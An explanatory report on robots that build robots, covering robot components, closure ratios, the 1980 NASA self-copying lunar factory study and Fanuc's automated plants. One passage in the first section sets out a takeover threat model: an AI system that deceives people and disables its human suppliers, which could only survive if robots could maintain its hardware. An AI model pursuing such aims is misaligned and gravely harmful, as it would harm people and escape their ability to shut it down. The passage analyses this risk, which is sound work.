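# Robots that make robots: how far robot production could run without people, and how fast it could grow

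## What a robot is made of and what it means for robots to make robots

An industrial robot is a machine that moves a tool or a workpiece under the control of a program. The most familiar kind is a jointed arm on a fixed base, which factories use to weld, lift, paint and assemble. A humanoid is a robot with arms, hands and usually legs, built to work in places made for people. The firms and laboratories that build either type of robot buy most of the parts, such as motors, gears, bearings, magnets, sensors and chips, from other factories, which use other machines and many people to make them.

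Robotic arms already help to manufacture other robots, and capable humanoids could later help to build factories and make components (Denain and Rivière, 2026, *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*). How far this could go depends on what a robot is made of and what it takes to make each part.

### An arm and a humanoid

The IRB 6710 is a large robot arm made by ABB for jobs such as spot welding and assembly. It lifts up to 210 kg, reaches up to 2.95 m and returns to the same point to within 0.03 mm, according to ABB's *IRB 6710*. The recycling chapter of ABB's *Product manual* (2023) lists the arm's materials. The base, frame and lower arm are cast iron, and the wrist housing, covers and motor housings are aluminium. The cables and motor windings contain copper, and the motor magnets contain neodymium and dysprosium, two rare-earth metals. The gears, shafts, bearings and screws are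 steel, the gearboxes contain oil and grease, and the cable jackets and seals are made of various plastics. The arm also has a few small circuit boards and a lithium battery.

An arm like this is only part of the machine. For ABB's much smaller IRB 120, the electronics that power the motors are in a separate control cabinet. One cable carries power from the cabinet to the motors, and another carries position data back (ABB, *Product manual*, 2022, wiring chapter).

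A walking humanoid has to carry all of this on board. Shen, Ramos Salinas and colleagues (2026), in *Arcadian*, describe one that stands 1.11 m high at the shoulder, weighs 20 kg and costs about $6,800 to build. It has 19 actuators: five in each leg, four in each arm and one at the waist. Each actuator moves a joint and combines a motor with gearing, bearings, a position sensor and drive electronics. The limbs are 3D-printed plastic shells with aluminium plates embedded where the load is greatest, and the torso is a frame of standard aluminium bars. The torso holds two 24-volt batteries, a small Nvidia computer, a sensor that measures the body's tilt, and a board that distributes power. Data cables link the computer to the actuators. Only the cut metal and printed plastic are specific to the design, and everything else, including every actuator, can be bought from a catalogue.

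Those catalogue actuators also account for most of the parts cost. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* puts actuators at 40 to 60 percent of a humanoid's parts cost, sensing at 10 to 20 percent, computing at 10 to 15 percent, and structure and batteries at 5 to 10 percent each. The actuators' share is even larger in a cheap robot with few sensors. *Demonstrating Berkeley Humanoid Lite* (Chi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) gives the bill of materials (the full list of parts, here with prices) for a humanoid 0.8 m tall. Its 22 actuators cost $3,512 of the $4,312 total, or 81 percent.

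### How one joint moves

iCub Tech's *ergoCub1 joints* lists the hardware in a research humanoid joint by joint. The joint that turns the head from side to side has a small electric motor, a sensor on the motor, a 100:1 gearbox and a second sensor on the joint itself. It can turn 45 degrees each way.

Suppose the robot's computer decides that the head should turn 30 degrees to the left. It sends that angle to the drive electronics, which compare it with the measured angle and work out how much torque (turning force) to apply. Arcadian's actuators do this with a common rule:

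torque = Kp × (target angle − measured angle) + Kd × (target speed − measured speed) + predicted torque

Kp and Kd are numbers that engineers tune. The first term pulls harder the further the joint is from its target, and the second damps the movement so the joint does not overshoot and swing back. The last term adds any torque the computer can work out in advance, such as the torque needed to hold a limb up against gravity.

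The drive electronics then set the motor's current to produce this torque, since the two are proportional. The current flows through coils of wire in the field of the motor's magnets, and the resulting force turns the rotor, the part that spins. In the brushless motors that most robots use, the magnets sit on the rotor and the coils stay still, so the drive electronics have to switch the current from coil to coil thousands of times a minute as the rotor turns.

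The motor alone would be of little use in a neck or a knee. Electric motors spin at up to 10,000 revolutions per minute but with little torque, as Northwestern University's *8.9. Actuation, Gearing, and Friction* explains, and most robot joints need low speed and high torque. A precision gearbox called a reducer makes this conversion. With a gear ratio of G, it divides the speed by G and multiplies the torque by slightly less than G, because some is lost to friction. At 100:1, a motor running at 3,000 revolutions per minute turns the head at 30, or half a turn per second.

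Gearing makes a joint harder to move from outside, because it multiplies the rotor's inertia by the square of the gear ratio, G. The rotor spins G times faster than the limb, so its kinetic energy is G² times what it would be at the limb's speed. A ratio of 100 therefore multiplies the inertia by 10,000. This hardly matters in a neck, but it matters a lot in a leg that hits the ground at every step, so Shen and colleagues chose actuators with low gearing and relatively strong motors. Some humanoids also have joints that work more like a piston. These joints replace the reducer with a planetary roller screw, a screw surrounded by threaded rollers, which turns rotation into a strong straight push.

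Bearings hold the turning parts in line and let them rotate with little friction under load. The whole joint is built around them, and in the larger Berkeley actuator, the size of one standard ball bearing determines the size of the unit.

The encoder, a sensor that reports the angle of a motor or joint, completes the control loop. The ergoCub neck needs two because its motor encoder only measures movement from the motor's position at switch-on. The motor makes 25 full turns as the head moves through its range, so that measurement alone cannot give the head's position. The second encoder, on the joint, reads the angle directly. With both readings, the drive electronics can correct the current, and the cycle repeats. On the Berkeley robot, the computer and the actuators exchange data 250 times a second.

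### The chain behind the robot

Final assembly is the most visible stage of robot production, but often a small part of it. Chi and colleagues estimate that the Berkeley robot takes about three days to assemble once the parts have arrived. Before that, a motor plant wound the coils and fixed the magnets in place, a gear or bearing plant ground steel to within a few thousandths of a millimetre, and a chip plant made the processors.

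Those plants rely in turn on machine tools, the lathes, mills and grinders that shape metal. The industry calls them mother machines. They make the production of all other machines possible, "including themselves", according to CECIMO's *Machine Tools*. The builder DMG Mori, for example, makes machine tools with its own equipment, as Cutting Tool Engineering's *Exploring mother machines* reports.

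A part comes out less precise than the tool that cut it, a rule that Keio University calls the copying principle. If nobody corrected for this, each generation of machine tools would be worse than the last. *RepRap* (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011) describes the same problem in the RepRap, a desktop 3D printer that prints many of the parts for its own copies. The builder adjusts each copy with screws until it is as accurate as its parent. This requires digital callipers, which the printer cannot make, so machines that copy machines need a supply of measuring tools as well as materials.

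Suppliers further back provide feedstock, which is refined material ready for shaping, such as steel bar, copper wire or plastic pellets. Smelters, refineries and chemical works come before them, and mines are at the start of the chain. ABB's recycling list can be used to trace the arm's frame back to iron ore, its windings to copper ore and its magnets to rare-earth mines.

One company once owned most of such a chain. Henry Ford began building the River Rouge complex outside Detroit in 1918. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes how the complex took in iron ore, limestone, coal and rubber, much of it from Ford's own mines and plantations, and turned out finished cars. It made its own steel, glass, tyres and engines. This is good evidence that one company can make a complicated product from raw materials. But to copy itself, River Rouge would also have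 had to make blast furnaces, presses and lathes, and people would still have had to run them.

All of this equipment wears out. For the small IRB 120, ABB prescribes regular inspection of the cables for cuts and abrasion, a check of the timing belts every 36 months, and new batteries when the old ones run low. The robot may need a complete overhaul after about 30,000 hours on average, which is less than three and a half years of continuous running. ABB reserves maintenance of the IRB 120 for qualified personnel. Its manual for the large arm has separate procedures for replacing the motors and gearboxes on individual axes and for changing the gearbox oil. Every lathe, furnace and mining truck in the chain needs similar care, so a robot workforce that could build robots but not repair lathes would decline as the lathes wore out.

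"Robots make robots" describes an arm that tightens the screws on another arm while people do everything else. It would also describe a production chain that ran without people from the mine to the repair shop. A 1980 NASA study divided the range between these two cases into four steps, Phases A to D, from copying with supplied parts to starting from ore.

The robots in such a chain do not have to look like people, either. *Toward deep automation*, an essay on AI and manufacturing, considers a product that needs 1,000 separate motions. A line of 1,000 simple devices, each making one motion, can do the work of 1,000 general-purpose robots. If each device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, the line produces 1,000 times as much for the money. The figures are illustrative, and they suit goods that a factory makes by the million. Somebody still has to assemble the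 devices and set up the line. The essay treats this work as minor because it happens rarely. That is fair for costs, but a chain without people would still have to do it.

Such a chain would matter for AI risk because AI systems run on hardware that people make, power and repair. As long as that holds, an AI system that destroyed or disabled its human suppliers would eventually stop working, and people could shut down a dangerous system by withholding their labour. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, studied whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, a pandemic or deliberate heating of the climate. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a RAND scientist argues that extinction would not be easy to bring about. The Sociable reports that, in all three cases, the researchers found AI would need four things: the aim of causing extinction,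 access to systems that control physical equipment, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to keep operating without human maintainers. Robots that could make and maintain robots, chips and power plants would meet the last requirement, and forecasters disagree widely about when that might happen.

### Closure and vitamin parts

Engineers call a production system closed when it can make everything it needs to copy itself. To test this for parts, Freitas and Merkle imagine the whole factory taken to pieces. The factory has closure only if it can make every piece. They see no reason in principle why machines could not pass, and they cite an argument that the factories of the United States, taken together, already do, because earlier factories made them. People run those factories, but Freitas and Merkle still count the system as self-copying because they ask only whether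 it produces its own structure. An economy can therefore be closed in their sense even if it would stop within days without its workers.

A vitamin part is one that a nearly self-copying system must still get from outside. The name is an analogy to nutrition. People can have children, but their bodies cannot make vitamin C, so they must get a tiny amount from food. The RepRap project's list of vitamin parts, *Category:Vitamin*, includes motors, chips, circuit boards, wiring, the power supply, grease, and nuts and bolts.

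Closure is usually measured by a closure ratio, the share of its inputs that a system makes itself. The ratio depends on what is counted. Jones and colleagues report that the RepRap printer makes 48 percent of its own parts by count, excluding nuts, bolts and washers. With those fasteners included, the figure is 13 percent.

The closure ratio is different again when measured by mass. The first two versions of RepRap both make 48 percent of their parts, but the first weighs 14 kg and the second 7 kg, with almost the same volume of printed plastic in each. At about 1.2 grams per millilitre, the plastic makes up roughly 10 percent of the first machine's mass and 19 percent of the second's, and somewhat less if the parts have hollow interiors. The ratio by mass nearly doubled because the designers removed metal, even though the printer could not make anything new.

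The mass of the missing parts also doesn't show how hard they are to make. Chips weigh almost nothing, so a robot factory that imported all its chips could still score very well by mass. But it would avoid having to build a chip-making machine, which Freitas and Merkle estimate weighs several tons, about 35,000 times as much as the few ounces of chips it contains.

Cost reflects some of that difficulty, but it also varies with local prices. A desktop printer makes the larger Berkeley actuator's housing, gears and shafts. These parts account for $4 of the actuator's $188 cost, and the motor accounts for $129. Printed parts make up about 6 percent of the whole robot's cost at American prices and about 3 percent at Chinese prices for the same design.

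Robots' share of labour hours is the closest measure of whether people are still necessary, but it is the hardest to count. RepRap makes parts, but a person puts them together, so its share of the assembly work is zero. A line of robot arms that assembled other arms from bought parts would do a large share of the assembly work but make none of the parts. The result also depends on whether the count covers only the factory or includes the motor plant, the steelworks and the mine. Even if robots did 99 percent of the hours across that whole chain, production would still stop if the remaining 1 percent were repairs that only people could do.

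Each of these ratios also depends on what counts as a raw material. Jones and colleagues ask whether an etched circuit board counts, or a plain copper-clad board, or only the copper, glass and resin. They leave the answer to what a reasonable person would say. Counting more finished parts as raw materials can raise a closure ratio a lot without any change to the machine.

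## The 1980 NASA lunar factory study and later measures of closure

In the summer of 1980, a team of four working for NASA designed a factory that would use lunar soil as its only raw material. It would dig and refine the soil, make parts, and assemble them to expand itself. Nobody has built it, so the design is not evidence that such machines would work. The study is useful because the team had to work out what a self-copying factory must contain, and most of their guesses were about steps where closure is hard.

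### How the study came about

Freitas and Merkle trace the study to a NASA workshop in 1979, where one group considered making a million tons of solar cells on the Moon. The group calculated that 100 tons of ordinary machinery would take 6,000 years to make them, while 100 tons of self-copying machinery would take less than 20. NASA then paid for a ten-week study of automation at the University of Santa Clara in California. Its organisers at first avoided fully self-copying machines, which were controversial. In the third week Robert Frosch, the head of NASA, insisted that the study include them, and Rodger Cliff, Robert Freitas, Richard Laing and Georg von Tiesenhausen left their group to work on the subject.

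That left them about seven weeks. The whole summer study, including three other teams, took roughly 10,000 working hours and cost less than $1 million. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) presented the results, but NASA's new leadership chose not to fund further work. Freitas helped design the factory, edited the report and later co-wrote its history, which means much of the record comes from one of the designers.

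### From a sea of parts to raw ore

The mathematician John von Neumann had already worked out in principle how a machine could copy itself. Freitas and Gilbreath describe his "kinematic" machine, which is surrounded by spare parts and carries a tape of instructions. It picks up a part, checks it against the instructions, throws it back if it is the wrong one, and joins the right parts together to build a new machine. It then copies its tape into the new machine and switches it on.

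Von Neumann's machine uses its tape in two ways. It first follows the tape as instructions for building the body, and then duplicates the tape without interpreting it. The tape therefore doesn't have to describe itself, which answers the old objection that a machine that copies itself would need a full description of itself, including a description of the description, and so on without end. Living cells use their DNA in much the same two ways.

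Von Neumann described the kinematic machine only informally, and his rigorous proof concerns a different model, a grid of abstract cells. The kinematic machine is also supplied with parts that are already fairly complicated. Self-copying can be trivial or extremely hard, depending on what the machine is given. As an extreme case, the NASA team described a robot that "reproduces" by pushing a fuse into another robot that is otherwise complete.

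The team therefore proposed a development programme that takes away the outside help in steps. *Feasibility*, the engineering section of the report, contains the four phases:

- In Phase A, a robot arm builds a copy of itself from supplied parts and subassemblies, gives the copy its program and turns it on. The copy must then build another copy. The team called this the Fertility Test, because a robot might build something that looks right but cannot build anything itself.
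- In Phase B, the robot gets extra parts and also assembles other useful products.
- In Phase C, the robot gets only feedstock, such as metal bars, sheets and ingots. It needs machines to turn these into parts, and it must be able to make the parts of those machines too.
- In Phase D, it gets only ores, minerals and soil. It must now also build and run the equipment that extracts every element, alloy and process chemical in the system.

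Von Neumann's machine would complete Phase A. The team expected Phase C to be much harder than Phases A and B, and Phase D to be the hardest.

### The 100-ton seed

The team produced two designs for a Phase D factory on the Moon. One was a large fixed plant that would build complete copies of itself nearby, with a solar power station covering tens of square kilometres. The other would start as a 100-ton "seed" and grow outwards from a disc 120 m across. The detailed mass estimates are for the seed design.

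| Part of the seed | Job | Estimated mass, tons |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder network | Radio beacons that let robots find their position | 1.0 |
| Paving robots | Melt soil into slabs for the factory floor | 12.0 |
| Mining robots | Dig and carry soil, level ground, tow broken machines | 4.4 |
| Chemical processing | Extract elements and make process chemicals | 15.3–76.4 |
| Parts fabrication, without electronics | Cast, cut and finish parts | 0.1–20.4 |
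| Assembly | Put parts together, store them, move them and make repairs | 6.1–7.2 |
| Central computer | Control the factory | 2.2 |
| Solar canopy | Supply electricity | 22.0 |
| Total | | 63.1–145.6 |

The team chose the 100-ton figure before estimating these masses. It was roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed, it lay between the results of earlier studies, and Frosch had used it in public. The team also assumed a copying time of one year, rather than deriving it, and then sized the equipment to produce 100 tons of itself in that time.

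The team sized the mining robots, for example, from the factory's need for about 4,000 tons of soil a year, or 0.127 kg a second. It allowed eight hours for each round trip to the pit, including time for repairs and other jobs, so the robots together had to carry about 3.7 tons per trip. A loader has to outweigh its load or it will tip over, so the team multiplied the load by a safety factor of 1.2 to get a total robot mass of 4.4 tons, which it split between two machines.

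Other estimates are much rougher. The highest estimate for the mass of the fabrication equipment is about 150 times the lowest, because the team based the estimates on the productivity of very different plants in earlier studies. The rows also add up to the total only if the electronics plant is left out. The team gave that plant's mass as 3 tons in one place and 7 tons in another.

### The kinds of closure

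A factory that copies itself needs closure of matter, energy and information. Matter closure means it can carry out every operation on materials needed to build a copy. Energy closure means it can supply enough power, in the right form. Information closure means it can direct all the work itself. A factory can have one kind of closure without another. For example, if people on Earth steered the robots by remote control, the factory could still copy all its hardware, but it would lack information closure.

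The team then applied three tests. A factory has qualitative closure if it can make every kind of item it needs, quantitative closure if it can make enough of each, and throughput closure if it can make them fast enough. For example, a factory that can make every kind of gear its machines use passes the qualitative test for gears. It fails the quantitative test if the local soil contains too little of some metal in the gears. Even with enough metal, it fails the throughput test if it must copy itself in one year but takes three years to cut all the gears.

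Freitas and Gilbreath turn these tests into a design procedure with eleven questions, such as whether the system can assemble all its machines, make all their parts, extract all the materials, and repair every subsystem. Wherever the answer is no, designers add a machine and ask the same questions about it. If the system is merely too slow, they can redesign the machines or accept a longer copying time. The team followed a similar loop for chemicals, adding reagents until the list seemed complete, but not for parts.

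### Does the list of parts ever end?

Each added machine has its own parts, which may require more machines. The team argued that closure is possible only if each part requires, on average, fewer than one new part.

The reasoning is a geometric series. Suppose a factory starts with 1,000 kinds of part, and each kind calls on average for r new kinds, which belong to the machines that make it. The first round adds 1,000 × r kinds, the next adds 1,000 × r², and so on. If r is below 1, the total comes to

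1,000 ÷ (1 − r)

This is 2,000 kinds when r is 0.5, 10,000 when it is 0.9 and 100,000 when it is 0.99. If r is 1 or more, the list never ends.

The argument holds only if r stays the same from round to round, and r would probably fall. A lathe contains bolts, shafts and motors that are already on the list, so each machine adds fewer new kinds as the list grows. A robot arm with no machine tools might start with r far above 1 and still end up with a finite list. The list can end, since human industry already makes all its own machines.

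Von Tiesenhausen and a colleague, Wesley Darbro, similarly argued that all existing machines contain a finite number of parts, so a finite number of operations and a finite number of machines could make them all. They added that there must be fewer operations than parts, because some machines make several kinds of part. This does not follow, because one part can also need many operations. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, an appendix to the report, uses an estimate of about 20 machining operations for a typical part. But the number of operations is still finite, which is all their main conclusion requires.

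Neither argument gives the size of the smallest closed factory, and the team said that nobody knew it. If r stays close to 1 for many rounds, the smallest closed system could be as large as an industrial economy. The team tried to avoid this by using fewer manufacturing techniques. They counted perhaps 300 distinct techniques in wide use and chose four for the seed: plaster casting, depositing metal from vapour, extrusion and laser machining.

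### How much soil makes a kilogram of factory

The team did calculate closure for chemical elements. Their measure was the extraction ratio R, the mass of soil that the factory must process to make one kilogram of product. For a single element n, the ratio is

Rₙ = Oₙ ÷ (Eₙ × Iₙ)

Here Oₙ is the element's share of the finished product, Iₙ is its share of the soil, and Eₙ is the fraction of it that the chemical plant recovers. The team assumed that the plant would recover 93 percent of every element.

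For example, suppose a machine is 60 percent iron, 39 percent aluminium and 1 percent copper. The team's lunar soil contains 13.2 percent iron, 6.8 percent aluminium and only 14.4 parts per million of copper. One kilogram of the machine therefore needs the iron from 4.9 kg of soil, the aluminium from 6.2 kg and the copper from 747 kg. If the plant extracts all three metals from the same soil, it needs 747 kg to get enough copper, so R is 747.

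If the plant processes only 6.2 kg of soil per kilogram of machine, it gets all the iron and aluminium it needs but less than a hundredth of the copper. Its closure, the share of the product's mass that it can supply, is still 99 percent. Supplying the last 1 percent would require processing 120 times as much soil.

The team found the same pattern in three mixtures that were more realistic. For the mix of 84 elements that American industry consumed in the mid-1970s, full closure required an R of 2,984. For "demandite", an imaginary substance of 28 elements that represents the average non-fuel resources people use, full closure required an R of 1,631. For the team's own factory, with 18 elements, it required only 45. In all three, an R between 2 and 14 was enough for more than 90 percent closure.

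According to the report, going from there to full closure takes 10 to 1,000 times as much soil. Freitas and Zachary (1981), who published the same calculations separately, put the upper end at 10,000 times. The team's figures are closer to the report's upper end, since even going from 2 to 2,984 is an increase of about 1,500 times.

The lunar factory's R is low because the team left out rare elements. Its 18 elements include no copper, nickel or rare-earth metals. The wires are aluminium, and iron is the only magnetic material on the list. The factory could not make ABB's industrial arm, which has copper windings and rare-earth magnets, unless the arm were redesigned. Leaving out rare elements also saves time, since the team estimated that a factory able to extract all 84 elements would need roughly 100 to 1,000 years to copy itself.

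Some of the 18 elements would be in short supply. The team sized the mining robots for an R of 40, a little below the 45 that full closure needs. At that rate, a year's soil contains up to 800 tons of silicon, but only about 200 kg of hydrogen, 80 kg of chlorine and 4 kg of boron. The chemical plant would have to recycle its reagents with little loss, and the team singled out hydrogen as crucial.

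R also measures closure only by the mass of elements. A factory with an R of 45 has enough of every element to build a copy, but it may still be unable to make a gear.

### The share that comes from outside

Several studies of space manufacturing from 1979 and 1980 had already reported closure of 90 to 96 percent. Those figures do not apply to a self-copying factory, because the plants studied made particular products and did not copy themselves. The missing 4 to 10 percent might include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, all of which robot production needs.

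The team measured the outside share with the "Tukey ratio", which divides the mass of outside supplies by the total mass of inputs needed to make a copy. A factory that supplies itself completely has a ratio of zero. Like the closure ratio, the Tukey ratio depends on what counts as an input. If a 100-ton copy contains 5 tons of imported parts, the ratio is 5 percent of the finished mass. If the 4,000 tons of soil also count as inputs, it is about 0.1 percent.

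### Two growth tables

The team calculated growth for two ways of organising the work. In the simpler one, each factory unit builds its own copy in a year. After a first year for setting up, the number of units N doubles every year, so after T working years

N = 2^(T − 1)

Each unit produces 100 tons a year, so N units produce 100 × N tons. The report's text gives 100 × log₂ N instead, which must be a mistake. For 512 units, that formula gives 900 tons a year, while the report's own table lists 51,200.

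In the faster version, all the units work together on the next copy. One unit takes a year to build it, two take half a year, three take a third, and so on. The time to make N copies is therefore

T = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N

For large N this sum is close to ln N + 0.58, so the number of units grows by a factor of e, about 2.72, each year. Money in a bank grows by the same factor if the bank pays 100 percent yearly interest continuously, whereas it only doubles if the bank pays the interest once a year. Both the number of units and the yearly output double about every 8 months.

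| Working years | Units, doubling yearly | Output, tons a year | Units, fast version | Output, tons a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 2 | 200 | 4 | 400 |
| 5 | 16 | 1,600 | 83 | 8,300 |
| 10 | 512 | 51,200 | 12,367 | 1,236,700 |
| 15 | 16,384 | 1,638,400 | 1,835,426 | 183,542,600 |
| 20 | 524,288 | 52,428,800 | 272,401,372 | 27,240,137,200 |

In the table, only the doubling version includes a year for setting up. The fast version leaves no time for this, because a single unit needs the whole first year to build the first copy. Adding a set-up year would delay all of the fast version's figures by a year.

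The report also counts in working years, each equal to two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory stands idle through the lunar night. For the fast version, the team wrote that output could reach about a million tons a year "in just 10 years", which means 20 calendar years.

Both versions assume full closure, no losses from breakdowns, no output for customers and enough room to keep growing. Two participants in the summer study argued that units packed side by side would soon block each other in, and that growth would then slow from exponential to quadratic. The team proposed leaving wedge-shaped corridors for the mining robots so that soil could still reach the middle of the growing disc.

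### What the team did not show

To prove parts closure, the team would have had to list every part of the seed and show that the factory could make enough of each within a year. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector* estimates that this would take tens of thousands of working hours even for a simple system, more than the entire summer study took. The team instead offered what it called a plausibility argument. Machines on the Moon would probably consist of the same general kinds of parts as machines on Earth, so if the factory could make those kinds, closure was plausible.

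The appendix names 24 kinds of parts as examples, including bolts, pulleys, shafts, springs and hoses, but not gears, ball bearings, magnets or sensors. The number of parts is also a guess. The team assumed that an average part weighs 0.1 kg, so a 100-ton seed would contain a million parts. They also assumed about 1,000 parts of each kind, which gives 1,000 kinds. To produce a million parts, a single casting robot would have to make a mould about every 30 seconds for the whole working year.

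Accuracy is a more serious problem. Plaster casting is accurate to about 0.1 mm on small parts. The laser that finishes them is accurate to about 0.01 mm per centimetre under close control, or 0.03 mm on a part 3 cm long. Makers of robot gears and bearings work to a few thousandths of a millimetre. The four chosen processes could produce brackets, housings and beams, but the team did not show that they could produce a precision gearbox. The team also said it did not yet know whether the factory could make all the parts of its own laser.

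The NASA study left microelectronics to a separate paper by William Zachary. The study's list of chemicals includes those needed to make chips, so the factory would have the right materials, but the argument about parts does not address whether it could build and run a chip plant.

Information closure depended on software that did not exist. Freitas and Gilbreath note that the mining robot's camera arm would need more advanced artificial intelligence than existed in 1980 to recognise obstacles and judge risks. An engineer whose mining system the team adapted had doubted that a front-end loader could run by itself at all, but the team disagreed. They thought the automation for making and assembling parts could be ready in 10 to 20 years with enough money, and cited a plant that the Japanese company Fanuc was about to open, where robots would help make robots.

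The team concluded that full closure was achievable in principle, but that partial closure might be more practical in the near term. The chemistry supports the claim about full closure fairly well. For parts, the team argued that human industry can already make all its own machines, which is weak evidence that a 100-ton factory could do the same.

### What later work has closed

Unlike the lunar factory, the RepRap printer has been built. It makes just under half of its own parts, not counting fasteners. In the 1980 study's terms, it does a small part of Phase C because it makes these parts from plastic feedstock, but it cannot complete Phase A because a person has to assemble the copy.

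Alex Ellery, a space roboticist at Carleton University in Canada, has worked on electric motors and computer chips, two things that RepRap cannot make. He proposes to 3D-print the motors from lunar materials and replace the chips with vacuum tubes, which do not need a chip plant. Like the designers of the 18-element factory, he changes the machine to suit what the factory can make. Motors and vacuum tubes are only components, so his work does not provide a closure ratio for a whole factory.

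In *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2013), Metzger, Muscatello and two other NASA researchers proposed sending the Moon a small set of advanced machines that could make only crude ones, rather than a seed factory that could copy itself. Each later generation would make better machines. Lunar industry would start at roughly the level of the 1700s and catch up with Earth's within a few decades.

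In the model by Metzger and colleagues, lunar industry needs far less mass from Earth than in the 1980 design. With 12 tons landed over about 20 years, it grows to 156 tons of equipment, including 60 humanoids. With 41 tons, it can reach 40,000 tons and 100,000 humanoids. The landed mass is about 8 percent of the final mass in the smaller case and 0.1 percent in the larger one. They call the assessment very rough, and it excludes the cost of developing the technology and operating the robots from Earth.

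Closure in this plan rises in steps, and electronics come last. The first generation arrives as complete machines. The second still imports its electronics in finished boxes. By the third, lunar industry makes its own circuit boards but imports the chips. The fourth builds large equipment such as lithography machines, which print the patterns on chips. The fifth makes the chips, and the sixth makes everything. Control also shifts over these generations, from people on Earth operating the robots to nearly full autonomy.

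These steps are a plan, not a measurement. Metzger and colleagues agree with the 1980 team that nearly full closure is vastly easier than full closure, but they do not think a growing industry could keep importing chips, because even these tiny parts would become too expensive to launch within a few decades. Their plan does not require every site to be closed, since one laboratory could make chips for the whole Moon and send them to the factories that build robots. They expect robots to build the lithography machines as easily as people do on Earth, after another couple of decades of improvement in robots' dexterity, vision and autonomy. The plan's claim to full closure depends on that expectation, which the model does not test.

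## Fanuc and other industrial robot factories

Fanuc is a Japanese company that makes industrial robots, machine tools and CNCs, the computers that control machine tools. *Lights-Out Manufacturing* (Wheeler, 2015) calls Fanuc's complex in Japan probably the best-known lights-out factory, one that runs for long periods with nobody on the floor. Visitors to Fanuc's plants can see which steps run without people, but they are less likely to see the people who set up and repair the machines or make the parts that arrive by lorry.

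### The plant announced in 1980

The plant that the NASA team cited was due to open near Lake Yamanaka in November 1980. According to Freitas and Zachary, Fanuc expected it to make about $70 million worth of robots and other electronic equipment in its first year, with only 100 supervisory staff. Within five years, output was expected to reach $300 million a year with 200 people, less than a tenth of the workforce of an ordinary machine factory with the same output.

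These were plans, and they do not show that robots would assemble the robots. The company history in Fanuc's *Integrated Report 2025* (2025) mentions a new factory in 1980 where unmanned machining (cutting metal to shape) ran at night. This fits a plant where machines made parts and people assembled them. A few years later, *Fanuc combines machining and assembly in FMS* (1983) described a new Fanuc factory where robots loaded the machine tools and assembled servo motors, the precisely controlled motors that move a robot's joints.

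Yamazaki, a Japanese maker of machine tools, had a similar plant. In a 1981 newspaper report, *Japan builds factory with no workers*, its managing director said the plant needed six workers on each of two shifts and nobody at night, while a conventional factory would need 250 on every shift. Time's *Brave new world at the factory* describes the plant at midnight, with machines milling eight-ton castings in the dark and a night watchman patrolling with a flashlight.

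### Fifty robots a day

Many articles repeat versions of a more striking claim about Fanuc. *Lights-Out Manufacturing* (2021), from the American trade association AMT, says that Fanuc has been a lights-out factory since 2001, builds about 50 robots every 24 hours and can run unsupervised for up to 30 days. Machine Design's *Barely There* (2023) attributes the same figures to "one estimate" without naming the source.

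The 30-day figure probably comes from Fanuc's machining. According to the company's history, in 2002 Fanuc put into practical use robot cells that could run unmanned for 720 hours, or 30 days. In these cells, robots load and unload machine tools that make parts, so the figure is not good evidence that Fanuc assembled whole robots without people for a month.

The figure of 50 a day is far too low for Fanuc's recent output. The company announced its 500,000th robot in December 2017 (Robotics & Automation News, *Fanuc marks production of 500,000th industrial robot*, 2017), and its total shipments reached 1 million in 2023, an average of roughly 230 to 270 robots a day over that period. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) gave a similar figure of about 8,000 a month during the recovery from the pandemic, with capacity for 11,000. If 50 a day was ever right, it probably described a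 much smaller operation in the early 2000s.

Robots assemble some of Fanuc's robots, but it is unclear how much of the work they do. In Controls, Drives & Automation's *Leading by example* (2021), the head of Fanuc Europe, Shinichi Tanzawa, said that production was almost completely automated. He said that more than 4,000 robots worked in Fanuc's own factories, and that robots at one factory were assembling new robots.

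Fanuc is more specific in *Introduction of Factories*, its current account of its plants. Robots do every step of making servo amplifiers, the electronics that power the motors, from mounting the circuit boards to testing. For the robot factory, however, Fanuc describes only what happens after assembly, when finished robots travel automatically to a test area for automatic testing. In the factories that make its machine tools and moulding machines, people still assemble spindles and heavy parts with the help of collaborative robots, which can work safely beside them.

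### How machining runs without people

According to TWI, a British engineering research organisation, factories first ran machines unattended by having workers load them at the end of the day shift and leave them to finish. Automatic feeding then let the machines keep running after they had used up that material.

A factory that Fanuc opened in 2018 to machine robot parts takes this much further. Fanuc's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* follows the parts through the building:

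1. A robot picks rough metal pieces out of a jumbled bin with an electromagnet or a suction gripper.
2. Driverless vehicles carry the pieces between the stages of production.
3. In one of 13 robot cells, a robot finds a piece with a camera, grips it and places it in a fixture that holds it for cutting. Each cell has four to six machine tools and four to six robots.
4. A large robot holds the machined part while a small one removes the sharp edges.
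5. A machine measures the part's dimensions, and a conveyor takes finished parts to the robot factory next door.

Fanuc says that two kinds of inspection, of screws and of a part's appearance, are still difficult to automate.

Long unattended runs also need a large store of material. Kusuda (2008), in *Direct input and output system*, argues that reports on Fanuc's 720-hour system had credited the robots and overlooked the equipment that moved material in and out, which Tetsuro Mori of Seibu Electric created. Kusuda's account is based on an interview with Mori, who had a reason to stress the equipment's importance, but simple arithmetic supports the point. If a cell has five machine tools and each finishes a part every 20 minutes, the cell needs 10,800 rough pieces and space for 10,800 finished parts over 720 hours. An automated warehouse can supply and store that many, but a worker's trolley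 would soon run out.

The cell must also recover from small faults. If one part in 1,000 caused a stoppage that needed a person, the cell would have about a 1 in 50,000 chance of getting through all 10,800 parts without help. If it could fix 99 percent of those faults by trying again, the chance would rise to about 90 percent. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why Fanuc programs its Tsukuba cells to repeat a step when, for example, a camera fails to find a part.

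Parts also have to stay within tolerance when nobody is checking them. Wheeler describes the test used by Midwest Engineering Systems, an American firm that builds automated production lines. It calculates a number called Cpk:

Cpk = distance from the average to the nearest tolerance limit ÷ (3 × standard deviation)

The firm wants a Cpk above 1.67, which means that the average must be at least five standard deviations from the nearest tolerance limit. For a shaft with a tolerance of ±0.01 mm, the standard deviation can be at most about 0.002 mm. At that value, about one part in a million would be out of tolerance.

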